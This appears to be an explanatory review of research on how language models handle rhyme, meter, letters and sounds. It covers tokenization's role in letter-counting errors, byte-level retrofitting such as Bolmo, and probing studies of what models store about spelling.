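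### Recognizing rhymes and writing them

Some chatbots are bad at finding the rhymes in other people's poems, even though chatbots have written rhymed verse for years. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to list the rhyming words at the ends of lines in a hundred poems in each of seven languages. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false rhymes.

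In English, the three models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. Two human experts who marked the same poems scored 0.88 against each other, and RhymeTagger, a simple program that learns which sounds tend to recur at line ends, scored 0.86. RhymeTagger had the advantage of working from phonetic transcriptions, while the language models received ordinary text. The language models' best result relative to people was in French, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with one expert as well as the experts agreed with each other.

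The models' mistakes suggest they relied on spelling. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days", and they grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes, though these words share only a final e. They also imposed familiar rhyme schemes on poems that didn't follow them. In one ballad where alternate lines rhyme, a model paired neighboring lines and listed "freak" and "poem" as a rhyme.

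Writing rhymes is easier than judging them in one respect, because a model writing a poem can keep to pairs of words it has often met, while a reader has to judge whatever pairs the poet used. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) found that models relied heavily on a small share of their rhymes in 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. Each model produced about 9,800 to 20,100 different pairs of words that rhymed within two lines of each other, but the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The human collection had only 1,442 poems, which leaves less room for repetition, so the real difference may be smaller. The study counted only pairs that a pronunciation dictionary confirms as rhymes, so it can't show how often the models tried to rhyme and failed.

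When the user prescribes the kind of rhyme, the writer loses much of that freedom. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked models for short Greek poems with particular kinds of rhyme, such as rhymes stressed on the third syllable from the end. Of 26 requests, Claude 3.7 met one in full, and GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 met none. A model could fail a request and still rhyme. For example, GPT-4o answered one request with two words that rhyme but are stressed on the second syllable from the end. Greek spelling marks the stressed vowel with an accent, so here the text contained the information that the model got wrong.

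### Writing in meter and scanning a line

Models can also produce verse with the right number of beats. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), 91.7% of GPT-5's haiku and all of Gemini 2.5's had the traditional 5-7-5 pattern and a seasonal word. That pattern counts morae, the short timing units of Japanese verse, so the result doesn't carry over directly to English syllables. The sample may also have been small, since 11 out of 12 is 91.7%.

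Identifying a poem's form can be easy too. *Poller* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Walsh and colleagues in which models accurately recognized fixed forms such as sonnets and sestinas. A model can recognize both without attending to which syllables are stressed, because a sonnet has 14 lines and a sestina repeats the same six words at the ends of its lines.

Full scansion is harder, even for a recent model. Tiryaki (2026), in *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on classical Turkish poems, whose meter depends on syllable length instead of stress. A syllable counts as long if it has a long vowel or ends in a consonant. Opus 5.5 chose the right meter from a list of 14 for 99.9% of the poems, but scanned only 63.6% of test lines without a mistake. Tiryaki's own program, built for this task, got 77.6% of the lines right. Choosing the meter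 is easier because every line of the poem helps to rule out wrong ones, while a full scansion requires a separate decision about every syllable, including those where the poet bent the rules.

The answer key may share some of Opus 5.5's tendencies, which would make that model's score slightly too high. Nobody had published scansions of these poems, so Tiryaki had three language models, including Opus 5.5, make them. Their task was easier than the test because they received the correct meter and a scholarly spelling that marks the long vowels. Even so, any two of them agreed completely on only 66% to 79% of lines. Most of the key is probably sound, since Tiryaki, who reads this kind of verse, checked 200 of the lines the models had settled and accepted 95.5%.

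These studies tested different models in different languages, so they don't prove that a model can write in a meter it can't analyze. Still, a good sonnet from an assistant is weak evidence that the assistant can scan a line the user has written. Few published tests measure how well current models mark stresses in English.

### What tokens contribute

Suvarna and colleagues suspected that splitting words into tokens destroys information about how the words are pronounced. They divided common words into those OpenAI's tokenizer keeps whole and those it splits. GPT-4 gave the correct pronunciation for 58% of the whole words and 49% of the split ones.

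But Claude 3 Sonnet, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, showed a larger drop between the same two groups, from 65% to 47%. Llama 2 and the two Mistral models also did worse on the split words. Different tokenizers often split the same words, so tokenization could still be a cause. But the results suggest that, as with letter counts, the split words may be harder for other reasons, such as less regular spellings.

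In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) measured the distance between a word's token boundaries and its syllable boundaries, defined as the share of positions between letters where only one of the two has a break. "Musical" has six positions where a break could go, and its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal". If a tokenizer splits it into "mus" and "ical", the breaks differ at three of the six positions, so the distance is 0.5. The models they tested counted syllables and gave pronunciations considerably better when the distance was zero than when it was above 0.25.

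This comparison is harder to interpret when the task is counting syllables, because a word whose token and syllable boundaries match exactly has as many tokens as syllables. A model could get the right answer by counting tokens, without knowing anything about the word's sound. Liao and Shi also found that the mismatched words have more relatives in other languages, such as German "Musik" for "music", so the two groups differ in more than their tokens. They describe most of their analysis as correlational.

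Showing models the letters of each word doesn't fully solve their problems with rhyme. Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters, which forces most tokenizers to separate them, and asked models whether two words rhyme. The answers didn't reliably improve, although the models' internal states did contain more information about rhyme. The internal states of ByT5, a byte-level model with 580 million parameters, contained about as much of this information as those of Llama 3.1, which receives tokens and is about 14 times as large. Byte-level input therefore seems to help a small model. But even with every letter visible, a simple classifier trained on either model's internal states misjudged at least 15% of word pairs, where guessing would get 50% wrong.

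Poetry programs that avoid subword tokens show a similar limit. CharPoet, a 2024 system for classical Chinese verse, works character by character. Each character is one syllable, so the model can directly track line length, which many classical forms prescribe. However, Yue and colleagues note that CharPoet doesn't handle rhyme. ByGPT5, a byte-level model from 2023, writes verse to a requested rhyme scheme and meter, but it learned to do so from poems, so its success doesn't come from access to individual letters alone.

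Seeing individual letters helps a model more when the spelling records more of the sound. In Ancient Greek verse, the spelling largely determines which syllables are long. *Stoicheia* (2026) describes a character-level model that labels each letter to mark where long and short syllables end. Its balanced accuracy, which counts rare labels as much as common ones, was 90%. A version with no prior training on Greek text scored only about two points lower, because it could work out most of the answer from the letters.

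Modern Turkish spelling reveals far less about pronunciation. In the Ottoman phrase *bi-vefanun payı*, the syllables *bi*, *fa* and *pa* are long and *ve* and *yı* are short, but the spelling doesn't mark the difference. A neural network that Tiryaki trained to work letter by letter scanned 55% of lines correctly, fewer than Opus 5.5, which receives tokens. Tiryaki's own program had access to every letter, but its score rose from 78% to 91% when it was given the scholarly spelling, which marks long vowels. English is probably somewhere between these two cases, since its spelling shows most consonants reliably but often doesn't show how vowels are pronounced and almost never shows stress.

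### Training, accents and planning

Training can make a large difference even when the tokens stay the same. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) further trained an Arabic model with 7 billion parameters on about 109,000 classical poems, each labeled with its meter. The share of the model's poems in the requested meter rose from about 26% to 95%, and none of the 3,481 test poems was an exact copy of a training poem. A separate program judged the meter, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a 69-point rise.

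The model could therefore write in meter despite its tokenizer, once it had seen enough metrical lines labeled with their meter. This supports the idea that ordinary training text contains too little about sound. However, a model that has learned to write in a meter may be unable to explain where the stresses or long syllables fall.

Differences between accents cause some apparent errors and probably some real ones. Plecháč and colleagues list "drawn" and "on" among the rhymes that language models missed, but those words rhyme for many Americans and not in standard British pronunciation. Training text mixes verse from both groups, and from poets whose pronunciation has died out, without marking the accent. A model may therefore learn that "drawn" sometimes rhymes with "on" without learning in which accents it does. Human experts in the same study also disagreed about weak rhymes such as "memory"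 and "amity", and even more about rhymes many lines apart.

A model that writes verse also has to plan. It produces a line from left to right, so by the time it reaches the last word, it has fixed most of the syllables and limited which rhymes make sense. Double rhymes in Chinese make this harder, and Yue and colleagues observe that people need extra time for them too. Reasoning can help because it lets the model work out pronunciations and try several endings before it commits to a sentence. The rhyming task doesn't separate these two benefits. But recovering a disguised idiom requires no planning of a line, and there too DeepSeek's reasoning model did better, scoring 98% against 66% for its other model. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from writing the sounds down.

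## Experiments that change the tokens or the training

A direct way to test whether tokenization causes letter errors is to give a model the same word with each letter as a separate token and check whether it does better. Two groups did this in 2024 and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Xu and Ma drew 500 English words at random and asked nine models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a certain string of letters, how long it is, and how many different letters it has. They then overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question tokenized as usual. In other trials they put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, which has a similar effect. None of these changes helped every model, and with the forced single-letter tokens the models did about as well as before or worse. They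 concluded that subword tokenization isn't the reason models fail at these tasks.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, got a very different result with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. They used random strings made from two different letters, such as "abbab", which tokenizers merge into groups of two to four letters. The model received each string in four formats and had to count one of the letters. In some trials it could give only the number, and in others the prompt told it to go through the string and write down a running count. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly, with 1,000 strings in each case.

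| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, number only | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, number only | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: abbab | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces: a b b a b | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas: a, b, b, a, b | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks: "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

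Only the last format gives each letter its own token. With spaces or commas alone, the tokenizer often joins a letter to the space or comma beside it. When GPT-4o mini received the longest strings without separators, it did hardly better than guessing, which would be right about 3% to 4% of the time.

On the strings of 10 to 20 letters, separating the letters added 21 percentage points when the model gave only a number, and the running count added 16 points when the letters stayed merged. Doing both added 67 points, far more than the sum of the two gains. On the strings of 30 to 40 letters, separating the letters added 1.5 points and the running count subtracted 4.4, but together they added 50. The model needs both the letters and a way to count through them, so it makes little sense to divide these errors into a share caused by tokens and a share caused by counting.

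Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with running counts. It was much better at the unbroken strings but showed a similar pattern. On 30 to 40 letters, it counted the a's correctly 51% of the time when the string was unbroken, 91% with commas and 87% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it did worse with quotation marks than with commas because the marks made its written count so long that it lost track.

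### Separate letters without a running count

Xu and Ma didn't ask their models to count step by step, but this doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. The results on the long strings do fit the idea that separate letters help only when the model counts in steps. On the shorter strings, however, separate letters also helped when GPT-4o mini gave only a number. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% for a's and from 33% to 58% for b's. With strings made of e and z, it rose from 27% to 60% for e's and from 31% to 61% for z's. Xu and Ma's words averaged only about nine letters, so their models should have gained something too.

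Their standard question was "How many r's in the word 'strawberry'?", and the answer could be up to 128 tokens long. This left the models free to spell the word out. Some scored higher this way than when told to give just the number, which suggests that they sometimes did spell it out. Accuracy also varied with the wording. Llama 3 was right 35% of the time with the standard question, 55% with one that began "Can you count", and only 22% with a longer prompt, written by an Anthropic tool for improving prompts, that asked for "a clear, concise sentence". The "Can you count" wording may have led the model to count through the letters more often, and the longer prompt may have discouraged it from doing so.

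The choice of letters also made this a poor test of counting. Each letter asked about occurred at least once in its word, and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer was "one" for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models, which scored between 27% and 61%, and come close to GPT-4o's 82%. Llama 3 was wrong on 65% of the questions, so it must have miscounted many letters that occur only once. In an example from Xu and Ma's paper, it counted two a's in "confusable".

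Perhaps the plural in "how many a's" suggested a number above one. Whatever the cause, a model that tends to answer with a number above one could still be wrong after receiving every letter separately. The lack of improvement would then be weak evidence about the effect of tokenization.

### Were the single-letter tokens too unfamiliar?

A tokenizer hardly ever splits an ordinary word into single letters with nothing between them, so such sequences are rare in training data. Forcing this unfamiliar split might have hurt the performance of Xu and Ma's models enough to cancel any benefit from making the letters visible.

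Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, show how badly unusual tokens can affect a small model with 50 million parameters. When they gave the model "The chef sighed and put the", it continued with "knife in his mouth". When they split the same words into unusual tokens, it continued with "au, and then he turned".

Xu and Ma have some evidence that their much larger models handled text split into characters better. They gave the models film reviews and tweets in this form and asked which feeling each expressed. With two possible answers, the models were right more than 90% of the time on ordinary text and only slightly less often on the split text, so they could evidently read it. But a few recognizable words such as "awful" are enough to judge a review, while missing a single letter makes a count wrong.

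Unfamiliar tokens are probably not the main explanation, since dashes, spaces and commas between letters are common in ordinary text and didn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues' best format may have had an extra advantage because it looks like a list in a computer program, and models train on a lot of code.

The two studies also differ in what a model loses when its tokens change. A model can use the usual tokens of an ordinary word to recall what it has memorized about that word, possibly including how many r's it has. Splitting the word may make some of this harder to use. The model has no memorized facts about a random string such as "abbabaab", so it loses nothing when the string is split.

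Xu and Ma's rejection of the tokenization explanation is too strong. They showed that separating the letters of ordinary words isn't enough to make these models count them correctly, but not that the models would have made the same errors if they had learned from text split into letters.

### Reasoning, mathematics and code

Xu and Ma's most useful result for the tokenization question is that GPT-4o, with its ordinary tokens, got close to 100% on all four tasks when they asked it to reason before answering. Llama 3 also corrected its mistake about "confusable" after writing the word out letter by letter.

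GPT-4o must therefore have learned how nearly all of those 500 words are spelled, but it could not reliably use the spelling without writing it down. This experiment indicates that a strong model fails on ordinary words almost entirely because it answers in one step. Tokenization still contributes, because the model has to recall the spelling when it cannot see the letters directly.

Other ways of prompting the models to reason worked too. The most consistent was to sample five answers and take the most common one, although sampling more than five didn't clearly help. Worked examples were less dependable. They improved the open models' letter counts but made most models worse at counting distinct letters.

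With random strings, reasoning alone was much less useful. GPT-4o mini got only 46% of the shorter unbroken strings right with a running count, and on the longer ones it did worse than when it gave just a number. For example, the string "bbaabbbabbbbbaaabbbb" has three a's in a row near the end, but the model's letter-by-letter list had only two there. It added up the listed letters correctly and so answered five instead of six.

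Few people have written about how a token like "abaa" is spelled, so the model has had little chance to learn its letters, and a running count based on the wrong letters will be wrong. In the 30-to-40-letter trials whose errors Zhang and colleagues examined, every wrong count of a's in an unbroken string was too low, as one would expect if the model was overlooking letters inside its tokens.

Even with separate letters and a running count, GPT-4o mini got only 56% of the longest strings, those of 35 letters, right. Hidden letters can't explain those errors. The model got 96.8% of strings of about 15 letters right, and if it made independent errors at the same rate per letter, it would have got about 93% of the 35-letter strings right. Something else gets worse as the text gets longer, perhaps the model's ability to keep its place.

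Some of the remaining errors also depended on the letter. In random strings of 80 to 100 letters, with each letter in its own token, the model counted z's correctly 62% of the time and e's only 52%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common letters such as e pick up more associations in training, which makes them harder to match. That explanation is a guess, but the gap shows that separate tokens don't make all letters equally easy to count.

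Xu and Ma compared general models with versions trained further on mathematical problems or formal proofs, and found no clear improvement on the letter tasks. Models with extra training on code did no better when they answered in ordinary language, but they solved the tasks perfectly when asked to write a Python program, which Xu and Ma then ran.

### The theory of counting in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, typically a few dozen in models of this size. Each layer updates the vectors at all positions in the text at the same time. This makes transformers fast, but it doesn't suit the way people count, which goes one item at a time:

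$$c_t = c_{t-1} + [\text{letter } t \text{ is the target}], \qquad c_0 = 0$$

The bracket is 1 if the letter matches and 0 if it doesn't. Each count depends on the previous one, so a string of n letters takes n sequential updates. Information in a transformer moves through the layers in order, so a model with L layers can make at most about L such updates before it answers. Making each layer larger doesn't change this limit.

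Writing a running count gets around the limit. Once the model has written "3", the next prediction can start from that number and go through all the layers again, so the number of available steps grows with the length of the answer. This is why Zhang and colleagues expect chain of thought to help so much with long strings.

The argument is weaker than it may sound, because counting belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems to which Zhang and colleagues describe transformers as limited. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve the problems in this class, and they can count because they may include gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. The limit applies to counting one item at a time, and there are other ways to count.

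A transformer can count letters using attention, the operation with which a layer combines information from different positions. If each r in "strawberry" contributes 1 and every other letter contributes 0, averaging over the ten letters gives 0.3, and multiplying by the length gives 3, without a running count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer with weights set by hand can count without going step by step, but they object that ordinary training doesn't seem to find such solutions. In the experiments they review, transformers trained to count failed on strings unlike those in their training.

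Averaging also gets harder as the text gets longer. One more r changes the average by 0.1 in a ten-letter word but by less than 0.03 in a string of 35 letters, so the model needs more precision. GPT-4o mini's falling accuracy on longer strings would fit either too few layers or too little precision.

For short words, the number of layers shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues themselves think a model of GPT-4's size has enough layers to count to ten internally, and Dai and Fan's tests with rows of identical items support this. So the theory is a good reason to expect errors on a 40-letter string, but it doesn't explain why a model would find two r's in "strawberry".

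Xu and Ma cite a 2024 proof by Yehudai and colleagues that a transformer's ability to count is limited by how many numbers its vectors contain, and that counting gets harder with more kinds of item. They tested this on sets of 500 words that had the same length but different numbers of distinct letters, and on sets that had the same number of distinct letters but different lengths. The number of distinct letters made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Llama 3, which isn't surprising, since English has only 26 letters and the vectors typically contain thousands of numbers. Accuracy did fall once words were longer than about ten letters.

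### Fine-tuning on letter questions

If a model answers letter questions badly, an obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. Conde and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT. Xu and Ma tried it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and measured how well the training transferred to other tasks. They fine-tuned four copies, each on 10,000 examples of one task, with the reasoning written out before every answer. The table gives each copy's accuracy on all four tasks.

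| Llama 3 fine-tuned on | Count one letter | Contains a string? | Word length | Count different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 58.2% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Count one letter | 70.4% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| Contains a string? | 30.6% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 31.4% |
| Word length | 28.2% | 56.6% | 74.2% | 22.8% |
| Count different letters | 45.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% | 87.2% |

The training doubled Llama 3's accuracy at counting one letter, to 70%, but made it worse at the other three tasks. If the model had learned to spell better, we would expect at least some improvement on those tasks too. It seems to have learned a procedure for one kind of question and then applied all or part of it to questions it didn't fit. Even 70% is lower than the 78% or more that a model would get by always answering "one".

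The training also damaged unrelated abilities. After Llama 3 learned to count different letters, its score fell from 79% to 73% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 69% to 60% on a test of following instructions. Xu and Ma trained only on letter questions, so a company could probably limit this damage by mixing in other material. But it would still have to include many kinds of letter question, because learning one kind can make the model worse at the others.

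### Splitting tokens at random during training

Tokenization can cause errors in two ways. It hides the letters in a user's question, which the experiments with separated letters were meant to undo. It also hides them throughout training, so the model has little chance to learn which letters each token contains. Sims and colleagues tested whether changing only the training would help.

Their method, StochasTok, first tokenizes the training text as usual. It then picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same thing. The token "example" might become "exam" and "ple", and a later step could split "exam" again. The number of attempts is normally a tenth of the number of tokens, so most of the text stays the same. Over the course of training, however, the same word appears split in many different ways in similar contexts. This makes the model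 more likely to learn that "example" and "exam" plus "ple" are equivalent.

Sims and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on web text, some with randomly split tokens and some with ordinary tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, with ordinary tokens, on multiple-choice questions such as which of four words has the most n's, which is the longest or which ends in "ad". The models trained with random splits soon answered almost perfectly, while the others never reached high accuracy. BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the merges in byte pair encoding, gave results in between. The random splits didn't lower scores on standard language tests.

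The models with random splits also seem to have learned more than the questions in the fine-tuning set. In one test, the fine-tuning questions asked only about strings of letters up to half as long as the word containing them. They were nearly perfect on longer strings too, while the other models got much worse.

Random splits can also help a model that has already been trained. One of the models had 30,000 steps of ordinary training, then learned the letter questions almost perfectly in another 2,000 steps with random splits. The same amount of extra training with ordinary tokens didn't achieve this. GPT-2 improved similarly after 7,000 extra steps.

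This is the clearest evidence that tokenization causes letter errors, because the models differed only in how the training text was split. It also shows that models can learn the letters in their tokens even though tokenization hides them. The successful models received ordinary tokens when they answered, just as the others did, but they had learned what the tokens contained. The main reservation is that the largest model Sims and colleagues trained from scratch in this way had only 275 million parameters. Today's assistants were trained on so much more text that they may already have learned most of what they would learn from the random splits.

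### Learning letters late

Larger models pick up spelling from ordinary training, though it may take a long time. In 2025 Cosma and colleagues used 19 synthetic tasks to follow how models with tokenized input learn about letters. The ability appeared late in training and then improved suddenly.

This could explain why models keep getting better at letter tasks even though their tokenizers still hide the letters. If so, models made errors in 2024 partly because text rarely reveals how a token is spelled and they hadn't trained on enough of it. This explanation also fits the results with random splits, which give models much more evidence of spelling. But we can't tell from synthetic tasks how much ordinary text a commercial model needs before it learns how its tokens are spelled, and it may learn rare tokens much later than common ones.

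### Converting a finished model to bytes

The most thorough change is to replace subword tokens in the input with bytes. Training a byte-level model from scratch is expensive, and developers of such models have struggled to keep up with the constant improvements in ordinary ones. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead converted an existing model, the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. *Nature* published the method in 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, LMU Munich reported that October.

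The converted model, Bolmo, keeps the layers that do most of Olmo 3's computation and adds small networks before and after them. The first small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, which at first closely match the old tokens. The Olmo 3 layers process one vector per patch, much as they used to process one vector per token. Another small network turns the result back into bytes, one at a time.

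The model reads one byte ahead to place the boundaries between patches. The word may or may not continue after "flower", and the right boundary may depend on whether the next letter is an s, as in "flowers", or a b, as in "flowerbed". With that extra byte, the model's boundaries match the old tokenizer's more than 99% of the time.

Minixhofer and colleagues trained Bolmo in two stages. In the first, they left the large network unchanged and taught the small ones to imitate the old input and output. For instance, Olmo 3 assigns one probability to the token "berry", while Bolmo assigns one to b, one to e after b, and so on. Training pushes the product of these probabilities toward Olmo 3's probability. In the second, they trained all the parts together so that the large network could learn to use the new information.

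The first stage used text equivalent to 9.8 billion tokens and the second 39.3 billion. Minixhofer and colleagues say the two stages together took less than 1% of the usual budget for training a model from scratch.

They tested how converting the model to bytes affected its handling of letters, using CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as spelling words and swapping or deleting letters, and EXECUTE, which has similar tasks in several languages. As a control, they gave the original Olmo 3 the same extra training without converting it to bytes.

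| Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the same extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (letters, English) | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| EXECUTE (letters, several languages) | 55.1% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | 55.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Code | 39.5% | 37.8% | 40.7% |

Bolmo scored 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE, but the control, which still received tokens, also gained 16 of those points. By this measure, about three quarters of the gain came from the training and one quarter from the bytes. On EXECUTE, about 85% of the gain came from the training.

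The likely reason is that the training text included exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words. They made up only about 0.04% of the text but covered 150,000 words. Minixhofer and colleagues created them with the software behind CUTE, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. But the exercises left out the words in the test, so the gain can't all come from memorized answers. Scores also rose in other languages, even though the exercises were only in English.

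Byte-level models did poorly without the exercises. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that theirs didn't otherwise learn about letters in such a short training run. Three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch scored between 51% and 54% on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3, which had probably trained on much more text. A model that receives every letter still has to learn what people mean by reversing a word or replacing its second letter, and ordinary text gives it little practice.

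Bolmo may also benefit less from bytes than it could, because its patches average a little over four bytes. The large network still receives one vector for several letters, and only the small networks handle bytes one by one. Without patches, though, the model would be much slower.

After the conversion, Bolmo scored 6.4 points below Olmo 3 in mathematics, but the control lost 5.5 points, so most of the drop came from the extra training. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of what it had learned because the new text was less varied. Bolmo was slightly better at code on average. It did better than Olmo 3 with 16 attempts at a problem, but on several tests it was less likely to write a correct program on the first try.

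Speed is another obstacle. Bolmo generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average about 6.6 bytes or more. Minixhofer and colleagues can train it to use longer patches, but in their tests with a smaller model, performance gradually fell as the patches got longer.

Developers don't have to repeat all their later training. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions, calculated how its weights differed from the original Olmo 3's, and added the differences to Bolmo. With no further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31% to 67%, about the same as that version of Olmo 3.

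Byte-level models trained from scratch may also be catching up with subword models. In *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026), the speech technology company Cartesia announced that its latest byte-level model matched an open transformer with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the computation and data. If that result holds for much larger models, efficiency will no longer be a good reason to keep subword tokens. The experiments with Bolmo suggest that developers would still have to teach such models to work with letters.

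## What models store about letters and sounds

When a model miscounts the r's in a word, it may never have learned the spelling, or may have learned it and failed to use it. Researchers can't tell which from the wrong answer alone, so they try to find out by examining the vectors that the model's layers compute for each token.

### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's vectors. To look for information about the letter r, a researcher takes the vectors of several thousand tokens, labels each token according to whether it contains an r, and trains the probe on most of them. The probe then has to classify tokens that weren't in its training set. The language model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

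$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \cdots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the vector. Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the score is positive for tokens with an r and negative for the others. Researchers call the list of weights a direction, because moving a token's vector along it raises the score.

In 2022, Itzhak and Levy, and separately Kaushal and Mahowald in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used probes to show that token vectors contain a good deal of information about spelling. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out a weakness in such tests. Token vectors also reflect length, and a ten-letter token is much more likely than a three-letter one to contain an e, so a probe could do better than chance without any information about particular letters.

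Even a well-designed probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. That information may be a by-product of another computation, and later layers may not use it. To test this, researchers change the vectors while the model is running and check whether its output changes. They may remove a direction from the vectors, or copy vectors from a run on one prompt into a run on another, a technique called activation patching.

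### Spelling a token letter by letter

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models with about 7 billion parameters a few worked examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and then a new token to spell. Every test item was a single token of at least five letters, so the tokenizer's splits revealed none of the spelling. Llama 3 spelled 94% of its tokens without a mistake. Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 59% correctly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70% on the fifth.

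Hiraoka and Inui then tried to read the letters from each token's vector before it entered the first layer, using a separate probe for each letter position. Linear probes couldn't do this, so the researchers used small neural networks. For every model except Amber, the first-letter probe was right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped with each later letter and fell further behind the model's own spelling.

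So the vector that a model looks up for a token doesn't seem to contain the full spelling. But the vector does identify the token, and later layers can store the spelling in their own weights and retrieve it from there. This is consistent with the 2022 results, because detecting that a token contains an e somewhere is easier than identifying its third letter.

To find where the letters appear, Hiraoka and Inui probed every layer just before the model wrote the next letter. For the third letter of "token", for example, the prompt ended with "t o" and the probe had to predict k. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers and usually fell in the middle ones. It then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, which in Llama 3 was a little under halfway through the network. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled also peaked at this layer. The model apparently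 retrieves the next letter from the token at that point.

The location of the sharp rise is more informative than the near-perfect accuracy in the last layers, because a model that is about to write k must have k in its final vectors.

Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 neurons in Llama 3 that contributed most to each letter position. Accuracy fell only slightly for the first two letters and much more from the third onward. They conclude that the model has learned spelling as a task, rather than simply extracting letters from the token's vector.

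A model that can write a word's letters in order may not have a list of letters that it can count, reverse or search by position. This would explain why ChatGPT could spell "riedenheit" letter by letter but not backwards, and why models have so much trouble locating a letter in a word.

### Rebuilding words from single letters

Models also turn separate letters back into words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary multiple-choice questions tokenized one character at a time.

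The researchers compared the vector at each character with the model's token vectors to see whether the model had rebuilt the words. They counted a word as recovered if its usual token was among the five best matches anywhere in the text. The table shows the results for a set of school science questions.

| Model | Correct, ordinary tokens | Correct, single characters | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
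|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Two interventions suggest that the models depend on the recovered words. In the first, Yang and colleagues subtracted the direction of a word's usual token from the vectors at its letters. The models answered far fewer questions correctly when the subtraction began in the early layers, but it made little difference when it began in the late layers, presumably because the models had already used the words. In the second, they blocked attention between the letters of each word. Doing this in the early layers reduced the number of recovered words and correct answers.

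The recovery score is a poor guide to which models handle single characters best, since Qwen recovered only about half the tokens but lost the least accuracy. Qwen may rebuild words in a form that this method doesn't detect. Within a model family, larger models generally recovered more words in their early layers and handled single characters better.

These results may help explain why Xu and Ma's models gained so little from receiving each letter as a separate token. If the early layers merge the letters into a word, the layers that produce the answer may be working mostly with the word again. But the questions Yang and colleagues used depend on what words mean, and a model might treat the letters differently when asked to count them.

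### Correct counts behind wrong answers

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested small models that did little better than guessing at how many times a letter appears in a word. Probes could still read information about the count from the models' early and middle layers. The researchers then used activation patching on pairs of prompts, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They copied vectors from one run to the other, one component at a time, and measured how much each component favored the correct count. Some components in the last layers made the correct count less likely. The researchers describe this as the model suppressing an answer it had already computed.

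Parts of this claim have simpler explanations. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so the probes may have relied partly on length, as the early letter probes could have. And in the models that nearly always answered "1", a late component that raises the probability of "1" would lower the probability of "2" or "3" whether or not the model had computed the count.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found something similar when models counted rows of identical items. In one case, the correct answer, 10, was among the top five candidates in the middle layers but ranked below the wrong answer 8. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe on the later layers predicted the true count with an average R² of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. The count was even easier to read from rows of identical items, which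 the model miscounted, than from rows of different items, which it counted correctly, so missing information is unlikely to explain the errors.

A probe with a high R² can still get the exact number wrong. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 20, an R² of 0.978 would allow a typical error of almost 1.

### Speech sounds

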